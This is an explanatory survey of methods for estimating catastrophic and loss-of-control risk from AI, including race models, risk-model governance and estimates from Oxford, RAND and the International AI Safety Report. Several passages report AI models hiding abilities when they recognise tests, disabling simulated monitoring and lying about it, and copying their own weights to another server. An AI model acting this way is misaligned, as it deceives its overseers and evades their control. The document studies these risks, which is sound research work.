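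Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they apparently overestimated how much the models of that period would help novices in the laboratory. Later models may help more. After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, given how badly forecasters had misjudged the pace of AI progress.

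### Starting from the system or from the threshold

The six-step method covers only the scenarios an analyst has chosen. To find dangers that nobody has listed, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the AI system in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapt a technique that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as browse the web or run programs) and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from each feature to possible harms and backward from each harm to the features that would make it possible, and record their assumptions.

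Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities. They do so because a neural network has no parts like pumps and valves, whose known failure rates nuclear engineers can often combine. They compare the network to a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. To find the likelihood band, an assessor can multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, 30% × 10% × 1% is 0.03%, which falls in a band from 0.01% to 0.1%. If one of the three figures were twice as high, the result would be 0.06%, which is in the same band.

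Bands make it harder to claim false precision, but they can also hide progress. If a safeguard cut a risk from 0.9% to 0.2%, the assessment would show no change, because both figures fall in the band from 0.1% to 1%. Murray and colleagues describe the choice of scenarios produced by the broad scan as systematic but potentially overwhelming. One solution would be to scan first and then model the worst dangers in detail.

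Jackson and colleagues take a third approach, starting from the threshold that a company or regulator doesn't want an AI model to cross. They break it into variables, such as the attacker's skill and the quality of the AI's output, and link these in a Bayesian network. The six-step models are also Bayesian networks, but very simple ones, in which each stage of an attack depends only on the stage before it and on a test score. The network that Jackson and colleagues propose could also include defences, and would show how close an AI model is to the threshold as evidence comes in.

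This approach can combine expert opinion with test data. Suppose an expert gives some step a 30% chance of success, and the analyst treats this opinion as ten observed cases with three successes. If testers then see 12 successes in 20 attempts, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. If the analyst had treated the opinion as 100 cases, the estimate would have been only 35%. The weight given to the expert can therefore affect the estimate as much as the test results do. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing and expect the first networks to be fairly small, because large ones need more probabilities than anyone can supply.

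### Unsolved problems

All of these approaches depend on tests. Once models can solve every task on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is more capable, and the experts' answers don't extend to models that are more capable still. Models may also recognise tests, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2, and hide what they can do. If a model's scores imply losses of $100 million a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has a hidden ability that would raise them to $1 billion, the expected loss is $280 million. The same hidden ability could affect every scenario at once, so Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh the others once risk models include it, which theirs don't yet.

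Another difficulty is that the factors can depend on each other. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, and higher success rates are likely to attract more attackers. Most current models ignore at least some of these links. Jackson and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that this is hard to fix because five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45. Estimating all those relationships could add more uncertainty than it removes.

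As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to observe the baseline, which is what those criminals would have achieved without AI. Incident databases rarely record whether AI played a part. Eventually, trials like Active Site's may be the only way to measure uplift, but nobody can run a realistic trial of state spying or a terrorist attack.

For catastrophic risks, the most serious gap in these estimates may be rare, extreme events. The experts' ranges describe their doubt about *average* damage, and people tend to picture an ordinary attack when they estimate an average. Suppose an ordinary attack costs $200,000, but one in 100,000 spreads out of control and costs $100 billion. Those rare attacks add $1 million to the average, five times as much as all the ordinary ones, so an expert who overlooked them would miss most of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues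 acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling extreme events separately. The total also omits scenarios that nobody has modelled. For this reason, participants in the workshop thought that many current methods give something like a lower bound, which can show that a risk is too high but not that a system is safe.

No AI catastrophe is on record, so analysts have little to check their estimates against. They can instead vary each input to see which ones change the estimate, or build several models with different assumptions. Workshop participants thought that agreement about which precaution works best could be useful even if the models disagreed about total damage. Such agreement is less reassuring if the models rely on the same experts and benchmarks. A better check is to publish predictions before a trial or the release of new crime figures, as Parry and colleagues did for Active Site.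 If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no rise, something in the model is probably wrong.

### What carries over to loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method can also apply to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on hacking. Analysts can still break a loss of control into steps, as Carlsmith did, ask experts for ranges instead of single numbers, and combine the ranges by simulation. Tests can inform the estimates for some steps, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer or get past a monitor.

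Researchers can't estimate the risk of losing control of AI by starting from a baseline without AI, because that baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Experts have to estimate the risk directly, with no past cases to start from. They also have no accepted catalogue of the steps that lead to loss of control, like the one cybersecurity analysts use for attacks.

Counting attackers and attempts is no easier. An analyst could count AI systems in use and their opportunities to cause harm, but copies of one model share the same flaws, so a million copies can't be treated as a million independent criminals. Analysts can also assume that a ransomware gang wants money, whereas a model that is able to escape human control may have no tendency to try. They would have to estimate that tendency too, and a model that had it might behave well in tests to avoid correction.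 Average yearly damage is a sensible measure for crimes that recur, but a permanent loss of control could happen only once, so the probability that it happens by a given date would be more useful.

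## How are laws and institutions built into the analysis?

Tests can show that an AI model is able to attack a power grid, but not whether it will have the opportunity. That depends on whether the developer releases the model, whether the law allows the release, whether a rival's progress makes the developer hurry, and whether grid operators have repaired their software. Suppose engineers estimate a 10% chance that a model would cause a catastrophe if its developer released it without safeguards. If the law has a 90% chance of preventing such a release, the overall risk is 1%. With the same estimate from the engineers, the overall risk is 8% if the law has only a 20% chance of preventing the release.

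### One attack, analysed three ways

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines an AI-driven cyberattack in 2040 that hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable. After years of deepfakes and propaganda, people no longer trust official information. Riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The story is a thought experiment with no probability attached, but it is detailed enough for researchers to use it to compare ways of analysing a catastrophe.

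Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, divide a catastrophe into the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the failure of people to prevent or contain it. In the grid attack, the critical system is the electricity supply, which hospitals and water companies need. The harm spreads through computer networks, and does so faster if the attacking program copies itself. Prevention can fail at any level, from an operator who ignores a warning to governments that never agreed to share information about attacks. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of institutional failure, since the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

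This approach shows what different disasters have in common. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars can all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without it would help against all of them. Similarly, a power grid that keeps running through a software failure is safer from human hackers and ordinary bugs as well as from AI. However, the institutional part of the scheme is the least developed. Avin and colleagues tabulated eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, but left out the prevention failures because including them would have split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government neglected veterinary surveillance calls for different laws from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

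Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external danger, here the attack. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it hits, such as a flaw in the software that controls the grids. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as how many grids use that software. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an attack in a given year and a 50% chance that it succeeds, and that 60% of people depend on grids with the flaw. The expected share of people who lose power that year is then 3%. Halving any of the three numbers halves that share, and a government may find it easier to make grid operators use different software from one another than to stop every attacker.

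Liu and colleagues use the formula to organise their thinking rather than to calculate. They accept that it is little help with hazards so overwhelming that no preparation would matter, which might include a hostile superintelligence.

They also classify vulnerabilities by origin, which shows where law can help. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and water, and no law can remove them. Others exist because nobody acted, as when a country has no backup power supply, or because people acted carelessly, as when a country centralises its grid without considering the effects of a single failure. A few are intentional. For example, an intelligence service may keep the software flaw secret to use it against other countries. In the scheme of Avin and colleagues, this would look like any other institutional failure, but it needs a different remedy because the people who could report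 the flaw want it to stay open.

Kasirzadeh adds the effect of time. In a decisive catastrophe, one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys or cripples civilisation. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society for years until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Suppose that the chance of a grid attack stays at 2% a year, but the chance that civilisation never recovers from one rises from 0.1% to 10% as these harms build up. Even if the attackers and their AI are no better than before, the yearly risk of permanent collapse rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, an increase that an analysis of the attack alone would miss.

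One objection to the idea of accumulative existential risk is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm would spread, but not that it would be permanent, since economies recovered. The case for an accumulative global catastrophe is therefore stronger than the case for an accumulative existential one.

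The distinction also affects which institutions are needed. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, many bodies would each watch one part of society and share their data, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system.

### Starting because a rival might

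These schemes treat institutions mostly as background conditions. But governments and companies also make choices, based partly on what they expect their rivals to do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse one such choice, whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which each AI system designs a better successor.

At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer heard people describe this choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if neither had. Other participants rejected the comparison, so Conitzer worked out when it holds.

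Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and its rival gets nothing from this. Each process also does expected damage of r to both players. The damage r is not a probability. It is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad the disaster would be compared with the benefit. For example, a 5% chance of a disaster 30 times as bad as the benefit is good gives r = 1.5. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player's payoffs are:

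| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Player holds back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, starting changes the player's payoff by 1 − r, so both players start whenever r is below 1. Each then gets 1 − 2r, which is negative if r is above 0.5. The choice is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 0.5 and 1. If r is above 1, even a player that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

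But a second process of recursive self-improvement might add no danger. Perhaps such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Each player would then get 1 − r if both started. A player whose rival has started gets 1 − r by joining in and −r by holding back, so joining is better by 1 however large r is. If the rival holds back, starting is worthwhile only when r is below 1.

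| How the damage combines | r | Payoff to each if both start | Best choice for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | 0.25 | 0.5 | Start; both gain |
| Adds up | 0.75 | −0.5 | Start; both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| Adds up | 1.5 | −2 | Hold back |
| Does not add up | 1.5 | −0.5 | Do whatever the rival does |

Game theorists call the situation in the bottom row a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other may as well do the same, because the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. Both would be better off if neither lit any. Conitzer suggests they might light candles out of habit if small candles had always been safe and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI companies may be in a similar position, since each is used to the others pushing ahead.

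In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement needs penalties because each side gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will, so inspections that provide this confidence might be enough. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two assumptions about damage. When r is 1.5, the game is already a Stag Hunt if the second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

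The game assumes that each player makes one clear choice, although companies may drift into recursive self-improvement gradually. It also assumes that the players agree on r, which real developers don't. When they disagree, one optimistic player can be enough to start the race. Suppose the damage is not additive and one player puts the chance of the disaster at 1% instead of 5%. That player's r is 0.3, so it will start whatever its rival does, and a more worried rival that expects this will start too.

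Assuming that a player neither gains nor loses from a rival's success is also a simplification. A different assumption would not change either player's best choice, but it would change when they regret the race. If a rival's success harmed a player as much as the player's own success helped it, the two effects would cancel out, and any risk at all would leave both players worse off than if neither had started.

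Conitzer's main reservation is that nobody understands the risks well enough to set r. At the same event, he joined a group that tried to list conditions for going ahead safely. Suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining fundamentally different outcomes.

### When rivals might slow down

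Other game-theoretic models reach conflicting conclusions about whether the danger can restrain a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it cannot. Tan models a race to artificial general intelligence that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin everyone. A player that waits still suffers if its rival causes the disaster, so the harm cancels out when the player compares waiting with racing. In Conitzer's shared-damage game, r cancels out in the same way once the rival has started. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

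Tan's proposed remedies would change the payoffs. If a developer had to pay for the harm it caused, it would face a cost its rival did not, so that cost would no longer cancel out. Sharing the prize would make coming second less frightening. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or leave survivors who could sue.

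Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result for two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If both think that losing control would be harmful enough compared with the advantage of winning, each has a selfish reason to pause. If they expect less harm, closely matched states tend to race, while a clear leader may pause even though the state behind it keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. In other cases, both prefer a joint pause but neither will risk pausing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the real race is a trust dilemma of this kind.

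The main difference is that Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, while Roussel and colleagues let both states choose. Tan's result is therefore a reason to seek an agreement early, before each side concludes that the other will never stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can adjust their speed over time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Both companies race when this danger is low and hold back when it is high, to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, depending on what each company expects of the other.

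The companies in this model care only about their own profits, so they may tolerate a high risk of disaster. Under its formulas, two equally advanced companies are jointly better off holding back only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If profits grow by 10% a year at full speed and 5% at the pace of safety research, the break-even risk is 5% a year, or about 40% over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily.

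Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This finding supports disclosure. In an older model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Roussel and colleagues describe, disclosure could instead reduce safety, since players who knew too much about a rival's progress spent less on it. The results may differ because players in that model made a single irrevocable choice, whereas the companies Fudenberg and Koh study can respond to what they see.

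The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But a company gives up little by making a public statement, so the statement is weak evidence that it would slow down while a rival was catching up.

### Estimates that depend on policy

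Roussel and colleagues use a 15% chance of catastrophe in a race, citing surveys of AI researchers such as Grace's. But nobody told those researchers to assume a race, and many probably allowed for some chance that governments would step in. If so, their answers understate the danger of an unrestrained race.

Forecasters can disagree about risk because they expect different policies, just as they can because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Suppose the risk is 4% with a strict treaty and 20% without one. A forecaster who gives the treaty a 75% chance will report 8%, and one who gives it a 25% chance will report 16%, even though they agree about the technology. Separate estimates for each policy, like the Delphi study's figures with and without mitigations, avoid this confusion.

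Conditional forecasts can make a useful policy look harmful because they don't isolate the policy's causal effect. Suppose governments pass strict laws only in dangerous circumstances, where the laws cut the risk from 16% to 8%, and pass none in safer circumstances, where the risk is 3%. The risk is then 8% given strict laws and 3% given no laws, even though the laws halve the risk where they are passed.

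Publishing an estimate can also change the policy on which it was based. Suppose governments will sign the treaty only if forecasters put the risk at 10% or more. If the forecasters announce 20%, governments sign and the risk falls to 4%. If they announce 4%, governments do nothing and the risk is 20%. In this case, no forecast stays correct once it is public. One can if governments respond more gradually. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by one point from a starting level of 20%, a forecast of 10% is correct.

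The best solution is to publish both conditional figures, 20% without the treaty and 4% with it, because they remain correct whatever governments do. But if governments sign, nobody can check the 20%, and critics may call it alarmist.

Forecasts about rivals can instead be self-fulfilling. In Conitzer's shared-damage game with r at 1.5, a credible forecast that one player will start gives the other a reason to start too, and a credible forecast of restraint encourages restraint. A report that a foreign laboratory is close to recursive self-improvement could therefore increase the danger even if it was wrong.

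Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the risk they perceive rather than the true risk. They point to open letters, official actions and opinion polls as signs that fear of losing control is growing, which in their model makes a pause more likely. They do not measure how much published estimates contribute to this change. Reassuring findings can also influence policy. Liu and colleagues warn that politicians may adopt a simple technical fix, such as paying for AI safety research, and neglect institutional weaknesses that would still leave society in danger.

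### Who builds and checks the models

If estimates can affect policy, it matters who produces them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues note in the paper on their 2026 workshop, it does not define these methods. Developers therefore have a lot of freedom in how they assess their own products.

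Some workshop participants thought developers should build at least a basic risk model, since they know their systems best. Outside evaluators would then check it, challenge it and add their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer's risk model. Japan's nuclear regulators had a similar conflict of interest because they also promoted nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

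Somebody also has to keep the risk models up to date. Most of them describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, but defenders learn, attackers change tactics and governments pass new laws. Participants generally favoured updating a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on a schedule. To notice such changes, the people in charge of the model need a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each, and current data, including records of how customers use AI systems. Developers hold those records, so an outside body could update the model only if developers cooperated or the law required them to.

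Publishing a detailed model of how to carry out an attack could help an attacker, so participants favoured several levels of access. The public would see the general findings, and trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Participants thought a model's structure (which factors it includes and how they are linked) would often be more useful to share than its exact probabilities, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

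Developers may still prefer not to reveal a danger before they have fixed it, because they could face lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for those who report such dangers in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to collect reports, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share safety data directly with their regulator.

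Another proposal was for a body, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that would compare models from many independent teams and publish an overall assessment. Jackson and colleagues caution that the climate panel's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that want conservative estimates, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies and governments. A smaller group of specialists could work faster, but it might struggle to win public trust or get the information it needed from developers.

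## What have academic risk centres concluded?

No body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compares risk models for AI yet. For two decades, overall assessments have come mainly from a few research centres that study AI alongside other threats to humanity. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which closed in April 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) does similar work outside any university. The Oxford researchers became known for giving numerical estimates of the risk, while the other two groups have mostly avoided giving a single figure.

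### Oxford's 2008 survey

In July 2008, participants at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the medians, including these:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
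| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

For a natural pandemic, the median estimate falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction. For AI, the median estimate is the same for a billion deaths and for extinction. The typical participant apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

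The often-quoted 19% total for extinction comes from these figures. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt", partly because the figures exclude blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20% and four leave the question blank, the median is 5% without the blanks, but 1% if they are counted as zero. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most scientists.

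### Ord's table

Toby Ord worked at the same institute. In *The Precipice*, he divided his estimate of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years by hazard.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
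| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |

If the hazards are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, close to Ord's published total of one in six. AI accounts for more than half of that total. Ord rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the 2008 median for extinction from AI was only five times that for nuclear war. Nanotechnology tied with AI in 2008, but in Ord's table it is one of five dangers with a combined chance of 1 in 50.

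Ord based his estimates for natural hazards partly on humanity's long record of survival, and for asteroids there are also good physical models. He kept his estimate for nuclear war low because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, and no solid account of how it could end civilisation permanently.

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI this century starts from the view, common among researchers, that there is roughly a 1 in 2 chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His estimate implies that, if such AI is developed, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 5. That is Ord's judgement, based on how hard it may be to give these systems human values. Someone who accepts the 1 in 5 but now considers such AI nearly certain this century would put the overall chance of catastrophe at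 about 20%.

Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means a range from about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis found this level of precision surprising. The objection is strongest for AI, where Carlsmith's low and high values for a similar danger gave about 1% and 40%, even though he had broken the problem into more steps than Ord.

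The same researcher couldn't tell what Ord meant by "unaligned AI". Ord focused on a system that seizes control in pursuit of its own goals, but he also mentioned deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. Other possibilities include an AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, or one that upsets the balance between nuclear powers as a side effect. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers only a seizure of control, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

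### What changed after the book

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord described how the risks had changed but gave no new figures, explaining that he had rounded the old ones heavily and that no risk had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had not clearly moved in either direction.

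Estimates of climate risk fell for two reasons. People reduced the risk itself by emitting less carbon than in the worst scenarios. Climate scientists also narrowed the range of warming they considered likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less likely even though the climate itself hadn't changed. An estimate of AI risk could likewise fall because developers made systems safer, or because researchers discovered that the systems had never been as dangerous as they had thought.

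Ord found the shift from game-playing programs to language models somewhat reassuring. Game-playing programs were trained to defeat an opponent and had no information about human values. Language models were trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, so the remaining challenge was to get them to be guided by those values. They were also not inherently agents, and because they learned from human writing, their abilities might level off near the human level. Ord welcomed the new interest from governments, but worried that a race between the largest technology companies would make it harder for laboratories to stop in an emergency.

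Two of the reassuring points look weaker in late 2026. Companies now routinely turn language models into agents, and AI systems have solved mathematical problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve. Ord's reasoning implies that both developments should raise the estimate.

### Cambridge and systemic weakness

*An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) collects work by researchers at the Cambridge centre and their collaborators. Beard and Hobson report that people often ask them what humanity should worry about most, a question they trace to ancient flood stories in which one man survives because he learns exactly which disaster is coming. They would rather explore many possible futures, and look for weaknesses that would make several disasters worse, than forecast the most likely or most dangerous future.

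Their clearest example is volcanoes, where the damage doesn't rise steadily with the size of the eruption. In the chapter on volcanoes, Mani, Tzachor and Cole compared the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes, and found places where even a fairly small eruption could do harm worldwide. If the same is true of AI, a moderately capable system that runs a financial network could be more dangerous than a much more capable one with no access to anything important.

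The Cambridge researchers use several methods to study AI. In his chapter, Shahar Avin surveys ways of exploring AI's future, from science fiction to risk analysis, and finds exercises in which people role-play a scenario particularly promising. Cremer and Whittlestone look for early warning signs of important advances. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, another contributor to the anthology, co-wrote the 2025 literature review on human extinction, which also stressed the obstacles to estimating a robust probability.

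The Cambridge approach does not reject numerical estimates. In their survey of ten estimation methods, Beard and colleagues complained that researchers still often repeated figures from poor applications of a method when better ones existed. The approach can help a government find precautions that work against several dangers, such as backup systems for food and electricity. It is less helpful for dividing a budget between AI and pandemics, which is hard to do without some comparison of the size of the two risks.

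### GCRI and the needs of decision-makers

GCRI has used fault trees and event trees, for example in Barrett and Baum's map of the routes to a superintelligence catastrophe. The map doesn't include probabilities, which is consistent with Baum's view that a risk is worth quantifying only when the number could affect a decision. For instance, if a precaution is justified whenever the risk is above 0.1%, decision-makers can adopt it without settling whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

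Baum also warns that several disasters can combine to cross a threshold that none would cross alone. A table like Ord's, with one row for each hazard, has no obvious place for a war that starts because of AI and leaves a country unable to contain a pandemic, since an analyst could list it under AI, war or pandemics. Baum recognises that important people often make decisions without any risk figures, so he thinks part of doing an analysis well is judging whether it is worth the effort.

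### RAND's search for a way to cause extinction

RAND is an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, not a university centre. Its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines how AI could cause human extinction, a narrower question than Ord's. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his collaborators, an engineer and a mathematician, chose this question because they doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers.

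RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tries to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considers only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation with survivors doesn't count as extinction.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
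| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed, even for more than 12,000 warheads | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first outbreak | Could not rule it out |
| Heating the planet with industrial gases | Someone would have to make hundreds of megatons without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

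The pandemic case shows how much harder it is to cause extinction than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the extinction threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to this, but an AI would still have to find and kill the people who had isolated themselves.

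Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four features. Vermeer stresses that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, in the sense that the AI would have to pursue extinction deliberately. He still considers it plausible that people could unintentionally build an AI with all four features.

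The RAND team gave no probability for any scenario and described the heating scenario as a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". Some coverage nevertheless gave the impression that RAND had dismissed the danger. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), for example, reported that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it also quoted the team's description of the heating scenario. The researchers also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods. Nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres, for example, could make up for a less lethal pathogen. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to extinction even if they couldn't cause it alone, which is the kind of interaction Baum had in mind.

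Critics of the RAND report think the order of events matters. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the report, one participant argued that killing everyone would be much easier for an AI that had already taken control, because it could order some people to kill others or to build weapons for a false reason, and would have no need to hurry. The obstacles RAND describes are most convincing against an AI that has to work in secret while governments still function, and weaker if humanity has already lost control. The report also relies on three people's search for methods, which can't cover everything a more capable system might invent.

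Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain danger. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI caused a disaster.

### The International AI Safety Report

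Another assessment from outside the university centres began at the AI Safety Summit that governments held in Britain in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries. It reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, an AI must have abilities that could defeat human control, tend to use them in that way, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. They report that experts disagree about all three conditions, with some considering extinction plausible and others considering any such catastrophe implausible. They do not treat the conditions as steps in a chain and multiply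 their probabilities, which is the method Carlsmith used.

Academic risk centres judged that the AI systems available up to early 2026 could not cause a loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In one experiment, researchers told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. A real loss of control would require them to combine several such abilities over a long period.

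This judgement could go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, agents would take roughly a year and a half to reach three-hour tasks. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview came only three months after the report. The two measurements may not be exactly comparable, but longer tasks were among the main things the earlier systems couldn't manage.

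*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, describes growing evidence of the abilities relevant to a loss of control but still considers them insufficient to cause one. It cites the International AI Safety Report for this assessment, so it is not a separate confirmation. It also notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

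A United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts published a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. According to Rudaw, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reported a similar warning about catastrophic harm. The quoted finding is about what science can prove and gives little indication of how likely the harm is, so people who put the risk at 0.01% or at 50% could both accept it.

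### Why the conclusions differ

| Group | Main method | Outcome | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Survey | Extinction by 2100 | 5% median |
| Ord, 2020 | Individual judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
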